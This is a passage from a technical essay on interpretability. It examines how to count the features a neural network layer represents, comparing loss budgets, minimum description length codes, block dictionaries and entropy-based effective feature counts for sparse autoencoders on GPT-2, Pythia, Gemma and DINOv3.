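Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the latents more directly by pushing layer 6 activations along the direction of a randomly chosen latent and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. At similar values of k, the purely end-to-end latents had the smallest effects, though they should have had the largest if end-to-end training finds the directions that matter most to the network. They caution that equal k may not be a fair basis for comparison and that they relied mainly on averages. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dictionary with a lower loss must consist of more influential directions.

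### A small component with a large effect

Recent evidence against using variance comes from Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for the parts of an activation that a model can put into words. For every token in the vocabulary, they estimated the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the token's chance of appearing, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it uses.

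They next computed a vector for each of many concepts by recording Claude's activation after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 lens directions accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance. To compare this small component with the remaining 93%, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced either the small component or the remainder of the item's vector with the same part of another item's vector, scaling both kinds of swap to the same size. Swapping the small component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

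The lens directions have a large effect on naming partly because they were chosen for their effect on the model's words. A second experiment therefore tested intermediate steps that the model never states. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first. Swapping the small component of an intermediate step changed the answer to match in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% when the remainder was swapped. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, its success rate fell to 6%.

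The naming experiment scaled both components to equal length, so these percentages compare their effects per unit of length. In the original concept vectors, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the small component, so its effect there could be larger than the percentages suggest. A related experiment partly addresses this concern. When the researchers injected a concept into the model's activations and asked the model what it detected, the remainder rarely led to a correct report, even at several times the strength.

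A small share of variance is not surprising in itself. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved that directions selected this way can explain arbitrarily little or much of the variance. The lens favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts, and neither property depends on how much the activations vary along those directions.

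Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of how many directions to combine somewhat arbitrary, and their lens covers only concepts that are single tokens. Shi and colleagues note that the study is self-published and uses proprietary models, and they found no replication of it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an outside study, applied the lens to the open model Minerva-7B and found it more useful for reading activations than for intervening on them. The Anthropic study also didn't test whether ordinary SAE reconstructions lose the small component. Its result shows that variance can be a poor guide to causal effect, but we can't infer from it how many latents a loss budget would add or remove.

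### Why a low average loss can hide missing features

The same study raises a problem for loss budgets. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except any that corresponded to words the model was about to produce. On ordinary text, most of the model's predictions changed little. On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, the strongest version of the removal reduced accuracy to nearly zero. A dictionary that omitted these directions might therefore meet a budget measured on web text but fail badly on reasoning problems, so the definition of the count must specify the evaluation text as well as k.

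Averaging the loss over tokens also means that omitting a rare feature barely changes it. If a feature matters for one token in a million, and leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 5, which is a severe error, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. If such features occur on different tokens, a dictionary could omit 29,000 of them within the budget of 0.145 from Braun and colleagues' comparison. That is more than the number of live latents in any of the three dictionaries. A separate limit on the worst errors, or on the loss for rare kinds of text, would catch some of these omissions, but the researcher would have to decide which kinds of text to include.

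Later layers can also limit an error's effect on the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes plateaus around the model's real activations, within which small changes have little effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim found that end-to-end dictionaries rely on such insensitivity. When they moved an activation towards its end-to-end reconstruction and beyond, the predictions barely changed up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

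If a network has two routes for the same information, removing one may barely raise the loss even though the network normally uses it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) demonstrated this in small language models whose parts exchange messages through a shared channel. When the models were given a second route, zeroing the channel made it look nearly unnecessary. But inserting a message from a different input still changed the answers, which showed that the models were using the channel. A loss budget would leave out features carried by a replaceable route, so it is better suited to counting the features a network needs than all those it represents.

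A dictionary can keep the loss low through computations the network doesn't normally use. Braun and colleagues' purely end-to-end dictionary matched the ordinary one on loss, but it left the activations in every later layer much further from the originals. Part of the difference was scale. The end-to-end dictionary's reconstructions at layer 6 averaged 31% of the original length, and the model rescales activations before using them, which hides the shrinkage. Correcting for scale brought the later activations considerably closer to the originals, but they were still further away than with the ordinary dictionary.

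For this reason, Braun and colleagues added the errors at later layers to the training objective. This made the later activations about as accurate as an ordinary dictionary's and produced the lowest count in their table. But it also brings reconstruction error back into the definition and requires choosing how heavily to weight that error against the predictions. Their weight was 50 times larger at layers 2 and 6 than at layer 10, and they think other settings might well work better.

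## Letting the shortest description choose the dictionary

A loss budget limits a dictionary's error but doesn't rank the dictionaries that meet it. A wide dictionary with few active latents can reach the same error as a narrower one with many, so comparing them requires a common unit for width and the number of active latents. The minimum description length (MDL) principle measures both in bits, as parts of a message that transmits the activations, and selects the dictionary with the shortest message.

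### Two-part codes

Suppose someone has to transmit a record of 1,000 days, 100 of which were rainy. Using one bit per day, 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, takes 1,000 bits. The sender can save space by giving common outcomes shorter codes. In information theory, the ideal length for an outcome of probability p is −log₂ p bits, which can be a fraction of a bit on average over a long message. If the chance of rain is 0.1, a dry day costs 0.15 bits and a rainy day 3.32, and the whole record costs 469 bits. The average cost per day is the entropy:

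H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The receiver needs the same probability to decode the message, so the sender has to transmit the 0.1 as well. This takes about 5 bits, because 1,000 days are too few to justify a more precise figure. The message now has two parts, the model and the data encoded with its help, and its length is

L(model) + L(data given the model),

which is 474 bits here. A more detailed model might give each day its own probability of 0 or 1. The data would then cost nothing, but listing the probabilities would take 1,000 bits. MDL selects the model with the smallest total, so extra detail in a model has to save more bits than it costs.

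A well-known weakness of this method is that the choice of code can make the result arbitrary. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that the same model can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. Its remedy is a universal code, which encodes the data almost as briefly as the best model in a family would, without specifying which model that is, though someone still has to choose the family.

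### Choosing a dictionary size for images

Signal processing had a version of the width problem long before sparse autoencoders became popular, and Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, used description length to solve it. They cut greyscale images into small patches and transmitted them in three parts:

L = L(dictionary) + L(coefficients) + L(errors)

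The coefficients specify which dictionary entries a patch uses, and with what sign and strength. The errors are the differences between the reconstructed patch and the real one, rounded to whole numbers. Pixel values are also whole numbers, so the receiver can rebuild the image exactly and nobody has to set an error budget.

Describing each dictionary entry takes m log₂ N bits, where m is the number of pixels in a patch and N is the number of patches. For a million patches of 8 × 8 pixels, that is nearly 1,300 bits, more than an entry saves if few patches use it. The method therefore learned a large dictionary and then deleted entries as long as this shortened the total description length. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011) presented an expanded version that halved the main term in each entry's description length and gave smooth entries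 shorter descriptions than rough ones. It also introduced a search that starts with no entries and adds them one by one until the total stops shrinking.

They tried three searches on a standard test image of boats, with patches of 64 pixels:

| Search | Dictionary size n | n / m | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting entries from a large dictionary | 170 | 2.7 | 5.13 |
| Adding entries, with full retraining each time | 34 | 0.53 | 5.19 |
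| Adding entries, with brief retraining each time | 20 | 0.31 | 5.22 |

By the MDL rule, the answer is 170, but the other two descriptions are less than 2% longer, so the result depends heavily on the search method. If these were a network's activations, only the first row would suggest superposition. Ramírez and Sapiro wanted to compress and denoise images, and a minimum this flat is harmless for that purpose because any size near it works about equally well. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to know the size itself.

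### Sending activations through a sparse autoencoder

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) suggested defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations, which would settle both what a feature is and how many there are. In the supporting experiment, researchers made sparse vectors with a known number of features and randomly projected them into 32 dimensions. They learned dictionaries of many sizes and measured the total information in each dictionary and its coefficients. When they plotted this total against the error, the curve "bounced" where the dictionary had the true number of features. Anthropic had no such result for a real network, but said finding one would be significant evidence that real features exist.

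Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, developed the idea into a rule for selecting SAEs. A sender has the activations x and runs them through the encoder. The sender then transmits the resulting latent activations z for every token, along with one copy of the decoder, and the receiver uses the decoder to compute the reconstruction x̂. The minimal description length at a tolerance ε is

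MDL_ε(x) = the smallest bits(z) + bits(decoder) of any SAE whose loss is below ε.

The loss can be either the reconstruction error or the rise in downstream loss, so this definition includes the same budgets as before. MDL is used only to choose among the dictionaries that meet the budget. The budget is necessary because this sender, unlike Ramírez and Sapiro's, never transmits the errors, so with no limit on the loss, the shortest message would be empty.

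The shortest code overall might be impossible to interpret, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement called independent additivity. It holds if the explanation of several active latents together is the sum of their separate explanations, so a person can study one latent without checking the others. An SAE's decoder meets the requirement because it adds up one direction per latent, whereas a general nonlinear decoder does not. The requirement also means that the number of bits needed to describe z is the sum of the numbers needed for each latent separately, with no reduction for latents that tend to occur together.

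If the sender knows how often each latent takes each value, its cost is its entropy. Without that knowledge, a simple upper bound is

bits per token ≤ k (B + log₂ n).

Each of the k active latents takes log₂ n bits to identify among the n latents and B bits to encode its activation. The bound leaves out the decoder because the sender transmits it only once, so its share per token is negligible with enough tokens.

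### The GPT-2 comparison

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrated the bound with three ways of sending an activation from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, all with B = 7. The first uses a published SAE, the second sends the 768 raw numbers, and the third uses a lookup table with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257.

| Code | Active latents k | Dictionary width n | Published bits per token |
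|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | none | none | 5,376 |
| Lookup table | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

They concluded that a reasonable SAE describes the activations in fewer bits than either the dense or the sparse extreme. However, the last figure, 13,993 bits, seems to be a mistake that comes from multiplying log₂ n by B. The bound adds them, which for the lookup table gives 1,999 + 7 = 2,006 bits.

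The comparison also favours the SAE, as the paper acknowledges, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are lossless. A standard result in rate-distortion theory is that sending a number with an average squared error of 7% of its variance takes at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 bits. A sender allowed the same error as the SAE could therefore transmit the 768 raw numbers in about 1,470 bits, which is close to the SAE's 1,405. The SAE's figure can also be reduced, to about 1,100 bits, because the order in which the sender lists the 65 latents doesn't matter and needn't be encoded. The SAE probably does compress the activations, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

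The lookup table needs entries only for the inputs in the data, not for every possible input. With a billion recorded activations, 30 bits are enough to specify which entry to use, and the reconstruction is exact. This description is more than 30 times shorter than the SAE's, yet the table explains nothing. Counting the bits in the dictionary rules the table out. It has one entry of 768 numbers for every token, which at 16 bits per number adds 12,288 bits per token however much data there is. Leaving out the decoder is therefore safe only when the dictionary has far fewer latents than the data has tokens.

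### Strokes, dots and whole digits

The only full search for a minimum in *Interpretability as Compression* used MNIST images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues fixed the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150 and trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities that reached it. They rounded the latent activations as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, which left about 5 bits per active latent. They computed each latent's entropy from the rounded values, added up the entropies for each SAE and compared the totals.

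Narrow dictionaries with many active latents had long descriptions because the sender had to transmit so many activation values. Their latents looked like dots and small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. In very wide dictionaries, only a few latents were active at once, but each took many bits to identify, and the latents resembled whole digits from the dataset. The dictionary with the shortest description was between these extremes. Its latents looked like pen strokes, which are recognisable but still appear in several digits.

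This is the best evidence that a minimum can fall at a sensible level of detail, and Ayonrinde and colleagues compare it to the bounce in Anthropic's synthetic data. But the SAEs were reconstructing pixels, so the experiment doesn't show that a network's activations have such a minimum. It also used a single tolerance. A looser one might well favour parts coarser than strokes, and a stricter one finer parts.

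### When splitting a latent shortens the message

Description length also gives a rule for feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues demonstrate it with two features, A and B, each either present or absent. A dictionary with two latents has one for each feature, and both activate when an input has both features. A dictionary with three latents has one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for A and B together, whose direction is the sum of the other two. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly.

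The three-latent dictionary always has fewer active latents on average, because it uses only one on inputs with both features, where the two-latent dictionary uses two. Minimising k alone would therefore always favour splitting. To compare description lengths, let each feature be present on 10% of inputs and let q be the share of inputs that have both. The description length is 2H(0.1) bits per input without splitting and 2H(0.1 − q) + H(q) with it.

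| Share of inputs with both, q | Average active latents, two-latent / three-latent | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The shortest description has two latents when the features are independent (first row) and three when they usually occur together (second row). The two-latent and three-latent descriptions are equally long at q ≈ 0.025, where the features coincide two and a half times as often as they would by chance. MDL therefore rules out some splits and requires others, so it is more discriminating than a rule based on sparsity alone.

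The requirement in the second row depends on independent additivity. If the sender could transmit A first and then use a different code for B depending on whether A was present, two latents would take only 0.680 bits. With codes that exploit all such correlations, both dictionaries would need the same number of bits to specify which latents are active, since knowing this for one dictionary tells you it for the other. The smaller dictionary would then give the shorter total description because the dictionary itself takes fewer bits to send. So whether this layer has two features or three depends on which codes we allow, even though its activations are the same in both cases.

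The features in the example are either on or off, with no strength to encode. If every active latent also needed 7 bits for its strength, splitting would save 0.07 bits at q = 0.01, more than the 0.016 bits it otherwise adds, and three latents would give the shorter description in both rows. One latent could replace two without adding error only if the two strengths always rose and fell together, so splitting real features would often increase the error.

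Ayonrinde and colleagues do allow one kind of dependence, in which a latent can be active only if its parent is. An ordinary SAE might have one latent for birds and one for all other animals. A tree-shaped dictionary would instead have a latent for animals, with a latent for birds below it. Only when the animal latent is active does the sender need to report whether the bird latent is too. If 10% of inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds, specifying which latents are active takes an average of 0.573 bits per input with the ordinary dictionary and 0.569 with the tree. Both have two latents, but only the tree has one for animals in general.

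### A weak penalty on width

The bound k(B + log₂ n) grows in proportion to k but only with the logarithm of n. For the GPT-2 dictionary, with k = 65, n = 25,000 and B = 7, doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so the wider dictionary has the shorter description if k falls to about 62, a drop of less than 5%. A dictionary 40 times as wide, with 1,300 latents per dimension instead of 33, has the shorter description if k falls to 52, a drop of 20%. A modest improvement in sparsity can therefore justify a much larger feature count.

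Applying the bound to Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT-4 shows where this leads. The law gives the width needed for an error of 0.45 at each k, and the last column converts the pair into bits with B = 7:

| Active latents k | Latents needed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 11,000 | 2,610 |
| 64 | 22,000 | 1,370 |
| 32 | 58,000 | 730 |
| 16 | roughly 250,000 | 400 |

Each halving of k nearly halves the description length, even though the dictionary becomes two to four times as wide. A loss budget alone did not determine k. Minimizing description length does, but it selects the widest dictionary in the table, and nothing there indicates that the trend is about to stop. In the MNIST experiment, by contrast, the description became longer again in the widest dictionaries.

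If a layer has an exact list of features, widening the dictionary beyond some point brings no benefit. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) consider a layer in which every activation is a sum of at most K out of M features, with all combinations of K features occurring in sufficient variety. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary, however wide, can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents. Latents beyond M would therefore add to the bits needed to identify each active latent without saving any elsewhere. A dictionary with fewer than M latents would sometimes need at least 2K active ones. With a million features and B = 7, the smaller dictionary would give a shorter description only if it had fewer than about 90 latents.

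Under these conditions, the shortest exact description would have M latents, and the count would be correct. (Peng and colleagues use "description length" to mean the number of active features, without converting it into bits.) But the conditions are demanding. Trained SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, and with an error budget of 0.45, a sender can often save bits by replacing several features with one rough substitute.

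### How the result depends on the code

If the sender has to transmit the dictionary, the feature count depends on the amount of data. A dictionary of 25,000 latents for GPT-2 contains 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 307 million bits at 16 bits each. This adds 307 bits per token when spread over a million tokens, but only 0.3 over a billion. With a million tokens, doubling the width shortens the description only if k falls from 65 to about 49, while with a billion it only has to fall to 62. The same layer would therefore appear to have more features if it were recorded for longer. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* avoids this by assuming that sender and receiver agree on the dictionary in advance, so its bits aren't counted.

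The treatment of errors matters even more. In the earlier fit for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with k near 60, 135,000 latents reduced the unexplained variance to 0.25, and a million reduced it to 0.22. The wider dictionary needs about 170 extra bits per token to identify its active latents. If the budget is 0.25 and errors within it don't count toward the description length, those bits bring no benefit, and the narrower dictionary gives the shorter description. If the sender must also transmit the errors to some fine precision, and the error shrinks by the same proportion in every direction, the wider dictionary needs about 330 fewer bits per token for the errors, so its description is shorter overall.

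Charging for the errors in this way removes the budget from the definition, because a dictionary with a large error automatically has a long description. We can then look for the width that minimises the total. With k fixed at 60 and 16 bits for each number in the dictionary, the Gemma fit gives these results:

| Tokens sharing the cost of the dictionary | Width with the shortest description | Latents per dimension |
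|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.8 million | 230 |
| 10 billion | 2.4 million | 660 |
| Unlimited | 4 million | 1,100 |

Only the first row lies within the range of widths that Engels and colleagues measured. This count doesn't require choosing ε, but it varies almost fivefold with the amount of data and also depends on the encoder. With the stronger encoder from Engels and colleagues, the count in the last row would rise to nearly 50 million, far beyond any measured width.

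The minimum is also very flat. If the bits needed to describe the dictionary aren't counted and errors are sent to a precision of 1% of the variance, the message is about 9,600 bits per token with a million latents and only 26 bits shorter with 4 million. Most of the message encodes errors that neither dictionary explains. As with the image of boats, a tiny difference in length corresponds to a large difference in the count.

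The precision of the latent activations has a smaller effect, but it can change which dictionary has the shorter description when the two descriptions are close in length. Suppose that doubling the GPT-2 dictionary lowers k from 65 to 62.5. The wider dictionary then has the longer description at B = 7 but the shorter one at B = 16. Ayonrinde and colleagues limit the choice of precision by rounding the activations as coarsely as the loss tolerance allows.

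A sender also has to assume a probability distribution, which determines the length of each code. Ramírez and Sapiro's dictionary ended with 245 entries when they fitted it using ordinary squared error, and 250 when they used a measure better suited to their assumed distribution of errors. The difference is small, but their expanded version started from 256 entries and also ended at 250, so the starting point may have had more influence than the distribution. Anthropic's researchers estimated their distributions from a 100-bin histogram and set its range by the largest value in any run, so the measured length of one dictionary depended partly on which others they had trained. They expected the exact formula to change.

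### Whether a fixed convention is enough

A defender of MDL can answer that every measurement needs conventions, and comparisons are fair if everyone uses the same ones. If two research groups agree on the data, the tolerance, the precision and the treatment of errors, they will rank the same dictionaries in the same order. Width and sparsity can't provide such a ranking, because one dictionary may be better on width and worse on sparsity. Ramírez and Sapiro similarly argue that description length is an intrinsic measure of a model's quality, so it can compare models trained with different settings without relying on their performance in a later application.

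The argument is sound for comparisons, especially when the differences are large. If one dictionary's message is half as long as another's, a change of precision or distribution is unlikely to reverse the order. The argument is less convincing for counts, because a count depends on where the description length reaches its minimum, and when that minimum is flat, a small change of convention can move it a long way. Agreeing on a convention would let two groups report the same number for a layer, but the number would still depend on the convention they chose.

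There is also no obvious convention to choose. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which applies MDL to explanations of whole networks, describes the complexity of an explanation as subjective because it depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing power. Its definition still includes a tolerance that the user has to set. A researcher can at least repeat the calculation under several conventions and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

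### Blocks of directions instead of single ones

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, made a comparison of this kind on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, to test whether single directions are the right units. The layer they studied has 768 dimensions. Some features vary continuously, such as the orientation of a curve, and an SAE tends to cover such a feature with many latents, one for each small range of orientations. Fel and colleagues therefore grouped directions into blocks of b. For each input, their encoder chooses k of G blocks and can use any combination of the b directions inside each chosen block. With b = 1, the method reduces to an SAE.

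Larger blocks always reconstruct better, because they give the encoder more freedom, so reconstruction error can't settle the matter. Description length charges for that freedom. For each activation, the sender pays for four things:

bits = log₂ C(G, k) + bits(coefficients) + bits(errors) + bits(dictionary) / N

Here C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G, and N is the number of tokens that share the dictionary. Unlike the description length used by Ayonrinde and colleagues, this one includes the bits needed to encode the errors, though only down to a chosen level of distortion.

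To choose that level, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and tested how well simple classifiers could still use them. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until the rounding had removed about 20% of the variance, so they used a distortion of 0.2 for the main results. For depth estimation, the limit was only about 10%. Testing performance justifies a budget better than picking a round number does, but the resulting budget depends on the task.

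Blocks save bits mainly because one label identifies several directions. Choosing 16 out of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, this activates 48 directions, which would take about 497 bits to choose individually from 24,576. But larger blocks have more coefficients to transmit. In the variant with perpendicular directions within each block, blocks of more than one direction gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every width and sparsity tested, and blocks of 2 to 4 directions gave the shortest.

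These comparisons fix the numbers of total and active blocks, so a dictionary with b = 3 has three times as many directions as the SAE it is compared with. The comparison is still reasonable because the description length accounts for the extra directions, but the SAE may not be the best possible one.

Fel and colleagues repeated the analysis at distortions of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and with two other variants, and blocks kept their overall advantage. The best block size was less stable. In a variant with fewer constraints on the decoder, it ranged from 1 to 3, so single directions were sometimes best, and another variant favoured larger blocks. The minima were shallow, and they consider the direction of the effect reliable but not any particular block size b.

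A separate measurement supports a value of about three. When blocks had room for 16 dimensions, the average block made substantial use of only two to four. In the vision model InceptionV1, a single block covered curves of every orientation, while an SAE had used a separate latent for each narrow range of orientations.

If blocks are the better description, we need a new unit for features per dimension. A dictionary of 8,192 blocks with three directions each has 10.7 blocks, or 32 directions, per dimension of DINOv3's layer. If an SAE gives each small range of curve orientations its own latent, it has many features where the block dictionary has one, even if both describe the same activations equally well.

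## Weighting latents by use instead of counting them

The counts so far weight every live latent equally. A latent for one narrow range of curve orientations adds as much to the total as one active on half of all images, so a wide dictionary full of rarely used latents gets a large count. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues instead weight each latent by its share of the dictionary's total activation.

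To compute these shares, they run a trained SAE over a dataset, add up the activations of each latent, and divide by the total for all latents. The shares p₁, …, pₙ add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities in the formula for entropy:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = exp(H(p))

F is the number of effective features, and F/m is the proposed measure of superposition. Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.56. Ecologists use the same formula to count species, so a forest with four kinds of tree in those proportions would have 2.56 effective species.

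Activation is a reasonable measure of the capacity a latent uses, because the SAE's training penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation, and a latent stays active only if it reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset that penalty. Bereska and colleagues argue that squaring the activations would give outliers too much weight, and that recording only whether a latent is active would ignore how strongly it activates.

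Rare latents add little to F. Suppose F is large, and call 1/F the typical share. Another latent with the typical share adds about 1 to F, while one with a hundredth of that share adds only 0.06. This is the measure's main advantage for wide dictionaries, whose extra latents tend to be rare. But a long tail of rare latents can still raise F. A hundred latents, each with a hundredth of the typical share, add 5.6 to F, although their combined activation equals that of a single typical latent.

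F is one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare items, so using F means choosing how much rare latents should matter. The Hill number of order 0 is the number of live latents, order 1 is F, and order 2 is 1/Σpᵢ². For the four unequal latents above, these are 4, 2.56 and 1.92.

### Tests on networks with known features

Bereska and colleagues first tested F on 100 toy networks of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and the sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999. The researchers took reference values from the matrix W, which maps features to directions. Both F/m and the older measure ‖W‖²/m, when calculated from W, correlated with these values at 0.99.

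They then treated W as unknown, as it would be in a real network. For each toy network they recorded 10,000 activations, trained an SAE with 40 latents on them, and calculated both measures from the SAE alone. F/m still correlated at 0.94 with the reference values. The older measure failed, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the expected range was 1 to 4.

The 0.99 correlation is weak evidence because it compares summaries of the same matrix. The 0.94 correlation is more useful because it includes the step that a real network requires. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would be just as high if F were always double the true number. The test shows that F puts toy networks in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show that F's values are correct.

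In the second test, Bereska and colleagues measured how F changes as the dictionary widens. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on multi-task sparse parity, in which a network receives 12 bits and a signal that selects one of three tasks. Each task has its own four bits, and the network must determine whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. They then fitted dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents with penalties from 0.01 to 10.

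With penalties of 0.1 and above, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, although a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, F was still growing at the largest dictionary size. The authors attribute that growth to feature splitting and consider the penalty a poor setting.

For this task they have a good reason, because only a limited number of features can help compute three parities. Nobody knows of such a limit for a language model, so a researcher who saw F growing in one could not tell whether the penalty was too weak or the wider dictionary was finding more of the network's features.

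### Two figures for Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model from EleutherAI, using existing dictionaries with 32,768 latents each. F was highest for an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. About 21,000 latents were active on the text they used, or 41 for each of the 512 dimensions in the MLP's output, but F was only 5,600, or 11 per dimension.

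The caption of the paper's figure instead gives this MLP 10,000 effective features, or about 20 per dimension. The main text also mentions a ratio of 20, a few lines after the count of 5,600. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both counts imply far more than one effective feature per dimension, but because they differ by a factor of 1.8, they are a poor basis for finer comparisons.

F does have a practical advantage over the live count in this layer. A live count keeps rising as more text activates rarer latents, whereas Bereska and colleagues found that F had levelled off by about 20,000 text samples. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, who trained the dictionaries, found that 44% of the latents in this layer's dictionary, or about 14,400, were active on a sample of 8,192 tokens, according to the documentation that the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. On the larger sample that Bereska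 and colleagues used, 21,000 were active.

### What splitting does to F

F softens the effect of feature splitting without removing it. Take four latents with equal shares and split one into two equal halves. Three latents now have a share of 1/4 and two have a share of 1/8, so

H = 3 × ¼ ln 4 + 2 × ⅛ ln 8 = 1.56

and F rises from 4 to 4.76, while the live count rises to 5. Uneven splits have a smaller effect. If one part takes 90% of the original latent's activation and the other takes 10%, F rises only to 4.34.

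Splitting a latent with share p into s equal parts multiplies F by sᵖ. So if a wider dictionary splits every latent in half, both F and the live count double.

Splitting a heavily used latent can raise F by more than it raises the live count. Suppose one latent has half the total activation and 50 others have 1% each, which gives 51 live latents and an F of 14.1. Splitting the large latent in half adds one live latent but raises F to 20. F is therefore stable under widening only if most of the splitting is uneven or happens among latents with little activation.

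Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that splitting can inflate F, and suggest looking for latents that always occur together, since these are probably parts of one feature. They tried to find such groups from the covariance matrix of the latents' activations, but this failed because the matrix's rank was, they expected, at most m, so the method could not detect more than m features. They now propose clustering the latents, or counting only those that separate from one another across dictionaries of several sizes.

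But looking for latents that occur together would miss an important kind of splitting. For example, the separate base64 latents for letters and digits tend to be active on different tokens, so co-occurrence would give little sign that a narrower dictionary had a single latent for both.

### Whether F counts interference-free channels

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. If this were right, F would be more than a convenient summary, because superposition would begin exactly at F/m = 1.

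The interpretation rests on Shannon's source coding theorem, which gives the shortest average code length for a sequence of symbols with known probabilities. A source with entropy H needs as many bits per symbol as a source with exp(H) equally likely symbols. Here, a symbol is the label of the latent responsible for one randomly chosen unit of activation, whereas a layer has to transmit the strengths of several latents at once.

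In one of the paper's examples, a network could have 1,000 features, most of them rare, and an F of only 50. By the authors' interpretation, 50 neurons could carry these features without interference. But a layer with m neurons can represent at most m features without overlap, however rarely they occur. With 50 neurons, the layer would have 20 features per dimension, so they would have to overlap even though F/m would be exactly 1.

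The shares also do not record which latents are active together, and interference depends on that. Shi and colleagues give an example of three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, a decoder with a ReLU recovers it exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, they sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features. When the three are equally common, F is 3 whether they always occur alone or always together.

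Representing an additional feature can lower F, although the paper lists as a property of entropy that adding a feature always raises the count. Suppose a layer has four features with equal shares and then gains a fifth that takes up 90% of the total activation. F falls from 4 to 1.59, although the layer now needs five perpendicular directions to avoid interference.

One experiment does fit the interpretation of Bereska and colleagues well. They used Tracr, a tool that converts short programs into transformer weights, so that they knew what each network computed. They built networks that reverse or sort short sequences, then compressed them into fewer dimensions. The reversal network started with 45 dimensions and had an F of about 12. It kept working until the number of dimensions approached 12, and below that its performance collapsed. The sorting network, with an F of about 10, behaved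 the same way.

The authors think these tasks resist superposition because each task needs most of its features on every input. If the features also have similar shares, F is close to the plain number of features, so the experiment cannot distinguish F from a plain count. The two differ when the shares are very unequal, as in Pythia-70M, where Bereska and colleagues found that a few latents have large shares and a great many have small ones.

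### The budget behind the penalty

F needs no cut-off to decide which latents count, but it still depends on how much error is allowed. Every value of F comes from a particular SAE, trained with a penalty λ that the researcher chose. That choice fixes an error level, which the researcher learns only after training. The paper's theoretical justification includes an explicit error budget, a bound D on the reconstruction error.

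For example, the dictionary for the Pythia MLP leaves 15% of the variance unexplained and has 69 active latents on an average token. The 5,600 or 10,000 effective features are therefore a count at what earlier sections call a budget of about 0.15.

The appendix makes F look less dependent on λ than it is. It gives a latent's activation as its contribution to the reconstruction divided by λ. If that were correct, λ would cancel out when one computes the shares. Minimising the SAE's loss for one latent, with the others fixed, actually gives

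fᵢ = cᵢ − λ/2 if this is positive, and 0 otherwise,

where cᵢ is the activation that would reconstruct the input best without a penalty. Subtracting the same amount from every activation takes a larger proportion away from weak ones, so it changes the shares.

For example, suppose two latents are active equally often but never together, and their best activations are 1.0 and 0.2. Without a penalty, F is 1.57. It falls to 1.49 at λ = 0.1 and to 1.24 at λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.4 and above, the weaker latent is never active, and F is 1. The features and their directions do not change as λ increases.

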